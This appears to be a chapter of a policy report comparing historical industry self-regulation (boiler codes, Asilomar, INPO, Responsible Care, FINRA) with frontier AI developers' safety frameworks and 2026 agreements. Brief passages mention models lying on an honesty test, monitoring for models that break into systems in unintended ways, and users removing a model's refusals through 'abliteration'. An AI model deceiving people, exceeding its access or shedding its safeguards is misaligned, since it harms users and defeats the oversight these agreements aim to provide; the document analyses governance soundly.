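Boiler explosions became much rarer over the following decades. *Pressure vessel safety*, an article in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's review, credits codes and standards for the reliability of modern vessels. That is plausible, because the code banned or restricted designs that engineers knew to be dangerous. In the lap-seam boiler, for example, overlapping plates hid cracks from inspectors. But steel and welding also improved, and many factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors. The code's construction rules applied only to new boilers, so they can't explain much of any improvement in the first few years. Because national totals can't separate the code's effect from that of other changes, a better test would compare explosions per boiler in states that adopted the code early with those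 that adopted it late.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. The biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could cause tumours in rodents, and colleagues worried that the altered bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on the most worrying kinds of experiment until an international meeting could discuss the risks. As far as anyone knows, all researchers complied.

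The meeting took place in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Berg and his fellow organisers invited about 150 people. Most were molecular biologists, many from outside the United States, and the rest included a few lawyers and a group of journalists.

Participants at Asilomar agreed that most of the research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that couldn't survive outside the lab. They also agreed to keep postponing a few kinds of experiment, such as those using DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

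In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines based on a stricter version of this approach. They set four levels of laboratory security and banned some experiments. A university that broke the guidelines could lose its NIH funding, on which most American biologists depended. Private companies had no legal duty to follow them but generally said they would. Britain set up its own advisory group in 1976 and later required laboratories to notify the authorities of their experiments. Many other countries adapted the American or British rules.

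A laboratory could have gained by breaking the 1974 pause and publishing first. But the pause was easier to keep because it covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months, with a meeting already planned for the end. The researchers also knew one another and relied on a small number of funders and journals.

Nobody can measure how the NIH's guidelines on recombinant DNA research affected safety. No outbreak of disease has been traced to the research, but that may be because the guidelines prevented an accident in their first years or because there was little or no danger to begin with. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978 as evidence accumulated that the experiments were less hazardous than people had feared.

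Critics objected to who was at Asilomar and what they discussed. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists were making public policy in private. The organisers had left biological weapons and the genetic modification of humans off the agenda, and had invited few people from public health or ecology and hardly anyone to represent laboratory workers or the public. Later critics, including Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, argued that the biologists had reduced a broad political question to a technical one that they were best placed to answer. In Callon's terms, the biologists had made laboratory containment the obligatory passage point.

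Berg defended the narrow agenda by saying that the participants had only a few days and could not have agreed on wider ethical questions. He was probably right, but the omissions caused trouble later. The Asilomar approach focused on keeping organisms inside the laboratory, so it gave little guidance for experiments designed to release them. In 1984 a federal judge blocked the first planned release of genetically engineered bacteria in the United States because the NIH hadn't properly assessed its effect on the environment.

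### Nuclear power

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979 released little radiation, but it frightened the public and the industry. Share prices fell across the electric utilities, including those with no connection to the plant. That December, the companies that operated American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its founding chairman explained the decision by saying that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee," a remark that *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) quotes from a history of the institute.

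The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends a team of experienced engineers and operators to each plant about every two years. They watch the staff work for a couple of weeks and give the plant a rating. INPO doesn't publish the ratings, but the companies' chief executives have learned them at private annual meetings, where an executive whose plant was badly run had to face the others whose businesses it endangered. The industry's mutual insurer also requires the operators it covers to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

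Peer pressure sometimes wasn't enough to make a nuclear plant improve. At the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the management for years with little result. The government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the company's board that its senior management was at fault, and the top executives soon left. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

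Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to INPO. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, operators around the world formed a similar association, which also sends teams to inspect members' plants.

American plants became more reliable. The average reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the mid-1990s. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who wrote the history that Barnett and King quote, considers INPO highly successful. But it is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare.

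The industry also had unusual advantages. It contained only a few dozen companies, and most were regional monopolies whose customers couldn't switch to a cheaper supplier. State regulators usually let them recover their costs through electricity prices, so a company that spent more on safety lost little by it. King and Lenox also repeat Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", ready to punish a company that ignored INPO.

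### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. By 1990, 14 percent of Americans had a favourable view of the chemical industry, down from 30 percent in 1980. In October 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose roughly 180 members made most of the industry's output, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that had begun in Canada a few years earlier.

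Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care, which had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. But the codes set no limits on pollution. For example, members had to reduce their waste continually, but each decided by how much and could count a cut in office paper. Members also assessed their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another, and in the programme's first decade the association didn't expel anyone for falling short.

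King and Lenox tested whether the programme changed what members did. Since 1987 American factories have had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency. King and Lenox used the reports from 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each plant's releases with their estimate of what was normal for a plant of its size in its branch of the industry. A company's score was the average for its plants, adjusted for their size.

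Large and well-known companies were more likely to join, as one would expect if they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were also more likely to join, which fits adverse selection.

In the main comparison, members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate was still negative but no longer statistically significant. That test is weak because it depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. The results are therefore good evidence that members didn't improve faster than non-members, but only tentative evidence that they improved more slowly.

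The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. By King and Lenox's company-level estimates, the annual rate of improvement rose after 1990 by about 11 percentage points among non-members and about 2 points among members. They suggest Responsible Care may have turned public attention towards the companies outside it. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully in 1990, which would have made them look worse at the start.

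A later study also found worse results for members. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and tried to correct for differences between companies that joined and those that didn't. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), by the same economists, found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents at members' plants. It counted accidents that killed someone or put at least three people in hospital. Members had more of these than non-members, 1.59 a year for every 100 plants against 1.12, but their plants may have been more dangerous to begin with.

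To separate the two explanations, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the fact that environmental law already required companies that released a lot of hazardous air pollutants to cut them. Responsible Care's pollution code cost these companies little extra, so they were more likely to join. That incentive to join shouldn't have directly affected accidents. The researchers estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. When they instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimate was only 0.66 accidents. The larger estimate was statistically significant only at the lenient 10 percent level, and the estimate for fatal accidents alone wasn't significant. Membership probably did reduce accidents, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

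Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the contrast with pollution in their presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* An accident costs the company a lot in liability and insurance, and managers can often prevent one just by being more attentive. Cutting pollution usually requires expensive new equipment, and many of the pollutants were unregulated, so companies gained little from cutting them. In the ten-plant example, this is the difference between a rule that saves the plant that adopts it more than it costs and a rule that mostly helps other people.

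Responsible Care did protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King examined 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000 and measured how other companies' share prices moved over the next five days. Before Bhopal, a typical accident reduced the value of other companies in the same branch of the industry by about 0.3 percent. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care, the loss was about 1.1 percent. Once the program began, the loss was negligible. It shrank mainly for accidents at members' plants, perhaps because members gave the public more information before and after an accident. But the program protected non-members' share prices just as much as members', so this benefit gave companies no reason to join.

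Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, found that members received fewer planned government inspections, and possibly more lenient ones. If members weren't reducing pollution any faster, this relief was a mistake, at least for environmental inspections. A weak voluntary rule can do harm if officials treat membership as proof of good behaviour.

King and Lenox recommended that informed outsiders check members and impose penalties. The association made independent certification compulsory from 2005, but this doesn't seem to have helped much. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (2018) found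 no significant effect on accidents either. One likely reason is that auditors can only enforce what a standard requires, and they can confirm that a company has a system for managing pollution even if its pollution hasn't gone down.

### Finance

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private organisation that oversees American broker-dealers, which trade securities for customers or for themselves. Its rules protect people's savings rather than their lives, but the firms it oversees face a similar problem. An honest broker bears costs that a dishonest one avoids, and fraud at one firm can scare customers away from the others.

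After the stock market crash of 1929, investment bankers wrote a code of conduct under a New Deal law that made such codes enforceable. The Supreme Court struck down that law in 1935. In 1938 Congress replaced it for this industry with the Maloney Act, which let broker-dealers form associations to regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The National Association of Securities Dealers registered under the act the following year. In 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA.

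Membership in FINRA's predecessor, the NASD, was voluntary at first, but the law let members deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, so few firms could afford to stay out. Since 1983, almost every broker-dealer that does business with the public has had to join. FINRA examines its members and can fine, suspend or expel them. Expulsion usually puts a firm out of business because it can no longer serve the public. The SEC must approve most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties. At least one proposal for a body to oversee AI developers is modeled on FINRA.

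With compulsory membership, a firm can't gain customers by staying outside the rules, but it can still break them. The economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru found that about 7 percent of American financial advisers had a record of misconduct, and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. These figures show that many offenders keep working in the industry, but not how much worse misconduct would be without FINRA, because, as with INPO, there is no comparable group of firms outside it.

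### Comparing the five cases

| | Boiler code | Asilomar | INPO | Responsible Care | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Explosions and conflicting state rules | Scientists' fears about new experiments | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Bhopal, 1984, and public distrust | The 1929 crash and later abuses |
| Founders | Engineers, with manufacturers, users and insurers | Molecular biologists | Nuclear plant operators | Chemical companies | Securities dealers, under an act of Congress |
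| Sanction | Illegal to install; refusal of insurance | Loss of research funding | Peer pressure, higher premiums, referral to the NRC | Expulsion, in theory | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the business |
| Role of the state | Wrote the code into law | Turned the agreement into funding rules | Separate regulator that could shut plants | Regulated separately; gave members some relief from inspections | Requires membership and approves rules |
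| Spread | Most US states and Canadian provinces | US guidelines in 16 months; similar rules abroad | All US operators; similar body worldwide | 45 countries by 2000 | Nearly all US broker-dealers |
| Measured effect on safety | Fewer explosions, but the code's share is unknown | No known outbreaks; original risk unknown | Fewer unplanned shutdowns, but the NRC also tightened its rules | Probably fewer accidents; no faster cuts in pollution | No clear estimate |

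All five rules became widespread, so they can't show why some safety rules spread and others don't. The boiler makers' agreement of 1889 is a useful comparison because it came from the same industry as the ASME code and had the support of a leading insurer. But no law required it, and states still adopted different rules. The ASME committee also had a broader membership and a more urgent problem to solve, so law may not fully explain why its code spread and the 1889 agreement didn't.

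Responsible Care spread widely even though members faced little penalty for breaking its rules. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop count 45 countries whose chemical industries had adopted a version by 2000, and other industries copied it. It was probably popular partly because members could decide how much to change. The number of companies that sign a safety standard is therefore a poor guide to whether it works.

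The early coalitions had more influence over what the rules contained than over whether rules would exist. Massachusetts was regulating boilers before the ASME committee existed, and some control of genetic research was likely once scientists had publicly described it as dangerous. But legislators who wanted a boiler law found a finished text that manufacturers already accepted, and the NIH adopted Asilomar's focus on containment and left out the same issues. A company that doubts a voluntary rule will work may still want to help write it, because the government may later make it compulsory.

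## What AI developers have agreed on safety, and who stayed out

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, began publishing their own safety rules in 2023, before any law required them to. Most of these rules take the form of a frontier safety framework, a policy in which the developer names a few capabilities that would make a model dangerous, such as being able to help a novice build a biological weapon. The developer tests new models for these capabilities and promises stronger safeguards once a model has them.

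### How the template spread

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, after taking advice from ARC Evals, a small research group that later became METR. It based the policy's structure on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous microbes. Anthropic's models at the time were at Level 2 and needed only modest precautions. A model that could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe would be at Level 3, which required better protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too capable for its existing safeguards, and to resume only when the safeguards were adequate.

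OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework. It graded models from low to critical on four kinds of risk, and OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored medium or lower with safeguards in place. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Its "critical capability levels" serve much the same purpose as Anthropic's levels and OpenAI's grades.

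Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum funds safety research and publishes papers on how to test models. In 2025 its members agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses in their systems. But the Forum doesn't inspect its members, and it publishes no penalties for those that fall short.

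Governments helped spread the template. Before the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to define the level of risk it would consider intolerable, explain how it would stay below that level, and publish a framework before a third summit in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its own limit. The signatories included Zhipu from China, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, and Mistral from France. Four more companies joined later, including the chip maker Nvidia.

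METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so eight of the twenty signatories, including IBM, Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, were missing from the list.

The early authors probably shaped the content of later frameworks, because companies that had no part in the first ones used the same structure. It is less clear that the early authors caused other companies to write frameworks at all, since governments were already pressing for safety policies and might have got them in some other form. The boiler code and the Asilomar guidelines seem to follow a similar pattern.

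### What twelve companies' frameworks share

METR set the twelve frameworks side by side in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). The elements it found are:

- capability thresholds that call for new safeguards
- security for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy
- safeguards against misuse once a model is in use
- conditions for halting deployment, and for halting development
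- tests that try to draw out everything a model can do
- a schedule for testing
- internal accountability, and a procedure for updating the policy

Not every company's safety policy includes every element. Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells to businesses, concentrates on harms its customers are likely to face and, unlike Anthropic, doesn't set thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Most of the other companies' policies cover biological weapons and cyberattacks, and several cover models that could automate AI research.

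The differences are in the details. Here is roughly how four developers defined their thresholds for biological or chemical weapons in late 2025:

| Developer | The model reaches the threshold if it could... |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use such weapons |
| OpenAI | give novices meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
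| Google DeepMind | help people with low or medium resources enough to add to expected harm on a severe scale |
| Meta | "uniquely enable" an attack scenario that Meta has identified (the point at which it would stop development) |

If a rival has already released a model that explains a dangerous procedure, a new model that explains it equally well doesn't uniquely enable the attack, so it may stay below Meta's highest threshold. It could still cross OpenAI's, because OpenAI compares it with the tools available in 2021. If every developer compared its models with whatever was already available, each release would make the next one easier to justify.

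Testing schedules also vary. Naver planned to assess its most capable systems every three months. Magic, an American start-up, planned to begin a full set of tests for dangerous capabilities once its models scored above 50 percent on a public coding benchmark.

### The pause pledge

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

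Kaplan's reason matches the ten-plant example, where each company is better off if all follow the rule but gains by ignoring it. Anthropic's rivals had already written similar exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind described some of its security measures as recommendations for the whole industry, since they would do little good if only one company took them.

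Anthropic did keep some demanding promises. In May 2025 it applied its Level 3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the threshold. The policy therefore led the company to add security and accept some blocked requests. But Anthropic gave up the promise that could have put it behind its competitors, and did so before it ever had to keep it. Nobody outside the company could have stopped or penalised the change.

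This is only one company, but it created the template and had the most reason to be seen keeping to it. If a developer can rewrite its pledge by itself, the pledge is closer to an endorsement than a commitment.

### Principles and testable standards

Unlike a principle, which gives developers a goal, a testable standard is precise enough that two independent auditors could examine the same model and reach the same verdict. It specifies what to test, how to test it and what result counts as a pass.

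Companies that agree on a pass mark for a safety test also need to agree on how to run the test. Suppose two companies agree not to release a model that can complete more than 20 percent of a set of simulated computer break-ins. Their models are identical, and each has a 4 percent chance of completing any given break-in on a single attempt. One company allows one attempt per break-in and measures 4 percent. The other allows ten and counts a success if any of them works. If the attempts are independent, it measures about 34 percent (1 − 0.96<sup>10</sup>). The same model passes at one company and fails at the other, even though both have kept to the agreement.

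In August 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI published exact limits that a model had to meet before release. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 forbidden questions, mainly about weapons, and lie less than half the time on a test of honesty called MASK. Anyone with the questions could check the results, but the honesty limit was a poor test because a model could lie 49 percent of the time and still pass.

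The Dumfries House Principles are at the other extreme. King Charles III presented them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December 2026 to executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. No auditor could test a model against their principle that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) notes that the principles aren't designed to shape a future regulatory system.

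Most of the frameworks fall between these, closer to the New York railroad commissioners' "about five feet" than to an exact gauge. Three groups have since set out to write something more precise.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a standards body for frontier models, modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers. Developers would at first share new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release (Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026)). The body would write benchmarks for risks in areas such as cybersecurity (SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* (2026)). If it found major risks, it could coordinate a slowdown in development (Semafor's *DeepMind’s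 Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026)). Hassabis wanted industry to provide most of the funding, because the body would need expert staff and large amounts of computing. He hoped to have it running by the end of the year.

Hassabis' proposal quickly gained support from Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division and co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, according to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis' FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026). Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favoured a stronger regulator, a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power from its first day to block a model's release.

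For a while a body with federal backing looked likely. Three days after Hassabis published his essay, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, for a body modeled on FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). But the White House didn't go through with it, and the companies turned to a body of their own.

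OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nearly everything else known about the plan comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, a technology news site. Its *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported that the talks began before 12 September, when Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing. *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported on 24 September that the three companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

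The fullest summary of that report is by a journalist at the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The planned functions are:

- supporting tests by third parties before a model's release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made
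- certifying independent auditors

The third function matters most to whether principles become standards. *গুগল, ওপেনএআই ও অ্যানথ্রপিকের যৌথ এআই নিরাপত্তা সংস্থা গঠনের উদ্যোগ* (2026), an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo, describes it as turning the three companies' pledges into specific, testable standards. If the companies did this, it would be the first time competing frontier developers had agreed on more than a common outline.

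In September, the working group still hadn't decided whether the Authority would test models itself or leave that to others. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), already tests frontier models, but some members of the group doubted it had the resources to keep up. The group also hadn't agreed on rules for membership or a firm definition of a frontier model. It expected to leave Meta and many developers of open models (also called open-weight models), whose weights anyone can download, out of the first round of assessments. The standards might apply to these developers later if their models became capable enough.

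The group had discussed several well-known people for its senior posts, according to 李, including Sriram Krishnan, a former adviser on AI to President Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran President Biden's science office. Possible scientific advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded METR. The group hadn't yet formally approached everyone on the list.

Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, points out that nobody has explained how the Authority would enforce its standards. FINRA can expel a broker because the law makes membership compulsory. A private body of three companies has no such power, even over its founders. None of the three appears to have announced a launch by early December.

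### The White House Accord

Five days after news of the Standards Authority broke, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is one page long and has 308 words, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026). In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball calls it a continuation of the American policy of self-regulation.

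The National Law Review describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use, paying particular attention to cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of findings and makes sure managers fix the problems.

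The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. But they left open who may act as an auditor, what the auditor must test and whether anyone outside will see the results. They face no legal penalty for ignoring the accord, and no federal agency supervises it. The signatories acknowledge in the text that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

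On 3 December officials met the companies to set dates, with SpaceX representing xAI, which it had bought. According to the White House statement quoted by CNA (2026), each company agreed that by 31 December 2026 it would form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "will aim" to have held a meeting of its board committee.

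These dates make the accord more concrete than it was in September, because anyone will be able to see whether a company has named an auditor. But it is odd that the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards. Those standards are internal, so each company could write its own, and an auditor could then certify that six companies follow six different rules. Certification probably did little for the chemical industry's Responsible Care program for a similar reason.

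David Robinson, who had recently resigned from OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times that the accord was "no substitute for hard law". He added that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart, leaving little time for a voluntary process to mature.

### The Paris call

Governments outside the United States have also tried to write a common standard. On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting led to the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

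The official lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups. The next day, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but left out Sakana AI. According to the Canadian page, the declaration was open to new endorsements and still being updated, which may explain the differences.

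The signatories promised to build a common framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and methods. They also promised to publish their test results, except for anything sensitive, in a standard format in a public repository. This would let readers see when two results should not be compared, as in the break-in example, where one company allowed a single attempt and the other allowed ten.

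Developers also promised to disclose their models' known risks and to be able to shut down any model within their control, even during training. They would support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with existing practices, so a company that already allows some outside testing may not have to change anything. Signatories also committed to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, though this applies only where an authority has set some.

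*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration weak. The declaration contains no shared limits on risk. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) adds that the French announcement included no timetable or system of sanctions.

The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign the Paris call, although Bessent took part in the meeting. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* casts doubt on how effective the promises can be without the two countries that lead in AI. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the Paris call and the White House Accord. Google signed only the accord, Microsoft signed only the call, and Nvidia and xAI signed neither.

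The agreements are still compatible. A developer could hire an auditor to meet the White House agreement, publish its results to meet the Paris one, and join the Standards Authority. The agreements would start to compete if each produced its own detailed tests, because developers might then have to choose which set to design their safety work around.

### Chinese developers

Some Chinese developers have made safety commitments, although China was absent from Paris. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments in 2024, and 01.AI and MiniMax joined later, but none of the three was on METR's list of companies with published frameworks.

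In December 2024 a larger group of seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei, signed AI Safety Commitments drawn up by a domestic industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data and infrastructure, be more open about their models, and study the risks of advanced systems. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, compared these promises with those of Western companies in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (January 2025) and concluded that the two were converging.

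The Chinese commitments resemble the Seoul commitments in their principles, but they have no equivalent to the Seoul signatories' promise to name a level of risk at which they would hold a model back. The closest Chinese counterpart to a frontier safety framework came from a research institute rather than a company. In July 2025 the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety consultancy, published a framework with "red lines" for intolerable risks and "yellow lines" as early warnings. The laboratory then tested a range of Chinese and Western models and found that some had crossed yellow lines but none had crossed a red one.

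Chinese developers seem to have taken up the early coalition's general approach without joining it. They, like some signatories of the Seoul commitments, have adopted less of the part that would restrict them. This weakens the idea that one early group of companies imposed its template on everyone else.

### Why some companies object

According to 李, again citing unnamed sources, the White House had drafted an order for a joint public-private regulator. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government would do more.

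Zuckerberg set out Meta's general case two years earlier, in his July 2024 letter *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that they would ensure that "power isn't concentrated in the hands of a small number of companies". He qualified this in July 2025, writing that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". That month, Meta also declined to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

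Huang has made a similar argument about openness. When a journalist asked him in June 2025 about Amodei's warnings, he said safe development should happen in public: "Don't do it in a dark room and tell me it's safe." In September 2026 he called predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and said they weren't grounded in science. He was talking about the warnings, not the proposed standards body, but someone who thinks the danger is imaginary has little reason to support protection against it. Nvidia also earns its money from the chips that developers use for training, so a slowdown would hurt its sales.

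Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, objected more directly. In a blog post on 13 September, he accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but said the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers had already complained that summer about federal rules for frontier models that the government was keeping private.

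If a rule requires tests that cost $10 million per model, a developer with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.05 percent of it on each release, while a developer with $100 million spends 10 percent. The large developer might support the rule purely for safety reasons and still gain an advantage from it.

A company that runs a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, block some requests and turn it off. Open-model developers publish the weights, so they can't do any of this to other people's copies. Users can also remove the model's trained refusals with a technique called abliteration. Standards that rely on monitoring and shutdown therefore suit closed models better. But developers can't take back an open release, which is also a reason to test the model more strictly beforehand.

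The planners of the Standards Authority could answer part of the objection by covering only models above a high capability threshold, which they apparently intend to do. Small developers would then be exempt until their models became dangerous. But they would still have no say in where the threshold is set, and the founders, who would set it, would have an interest in the choice.

The agreements that the objectors have signed suggest that they object more to who writes a rule than to having one. Meta and Nvidia both joined the White House Accord, under which each company chooses its own auditor and no competitor judges its models. Cohere, Mistral and Hugging Face, which hosts open models for other developers, signed the Paris call, where governments have a large role. In the call, developers acknowledge the importance of preserving the benefits of open-weight development while dealing with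 the removal of safeguards, but they make no specific commitment on either. In Axelrod and colleagues' study of the Unix alliances, companies likewise seemed to care most about keeping a close rival from controlling the standard.

Their signatures are weak evidence of how much safety they would accept, though, because neither document yet requires anything burdensome. An objector can easily sign a principle and then resist the detailed standard later.

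### The agreements compared

| Agreement | Date | Members | Content | Verification | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI; later Amazon and Meta | Research, testing methods, sharing of information | No inspection of members | None published |
| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20 | Risk thresholds, published frameworks, no deployment above the company's own limit | Outsiders can read the frameworks | None |
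| Chinese AI Safety Commitments | December 2024 | 17 companies at first | Safety teams, testing, data security, openness, research | No required outside audit | None |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Internal controls, internal team, auditor, board committee | An auditor that each company hires | None |
| Paris call | 9 November 2026 | Six to nine governments and nine or ten companies, depending on the list | Common framework for testing, published results, shutdown mechanisms, incident reports | Independent evaluation where "appropriate" | None specified |
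| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Planned for late 2026 or early 2027 | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Certified auditors; its own testing role undecided | Undecided |

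## Whether early agreement would decide which AI safety standard prevails

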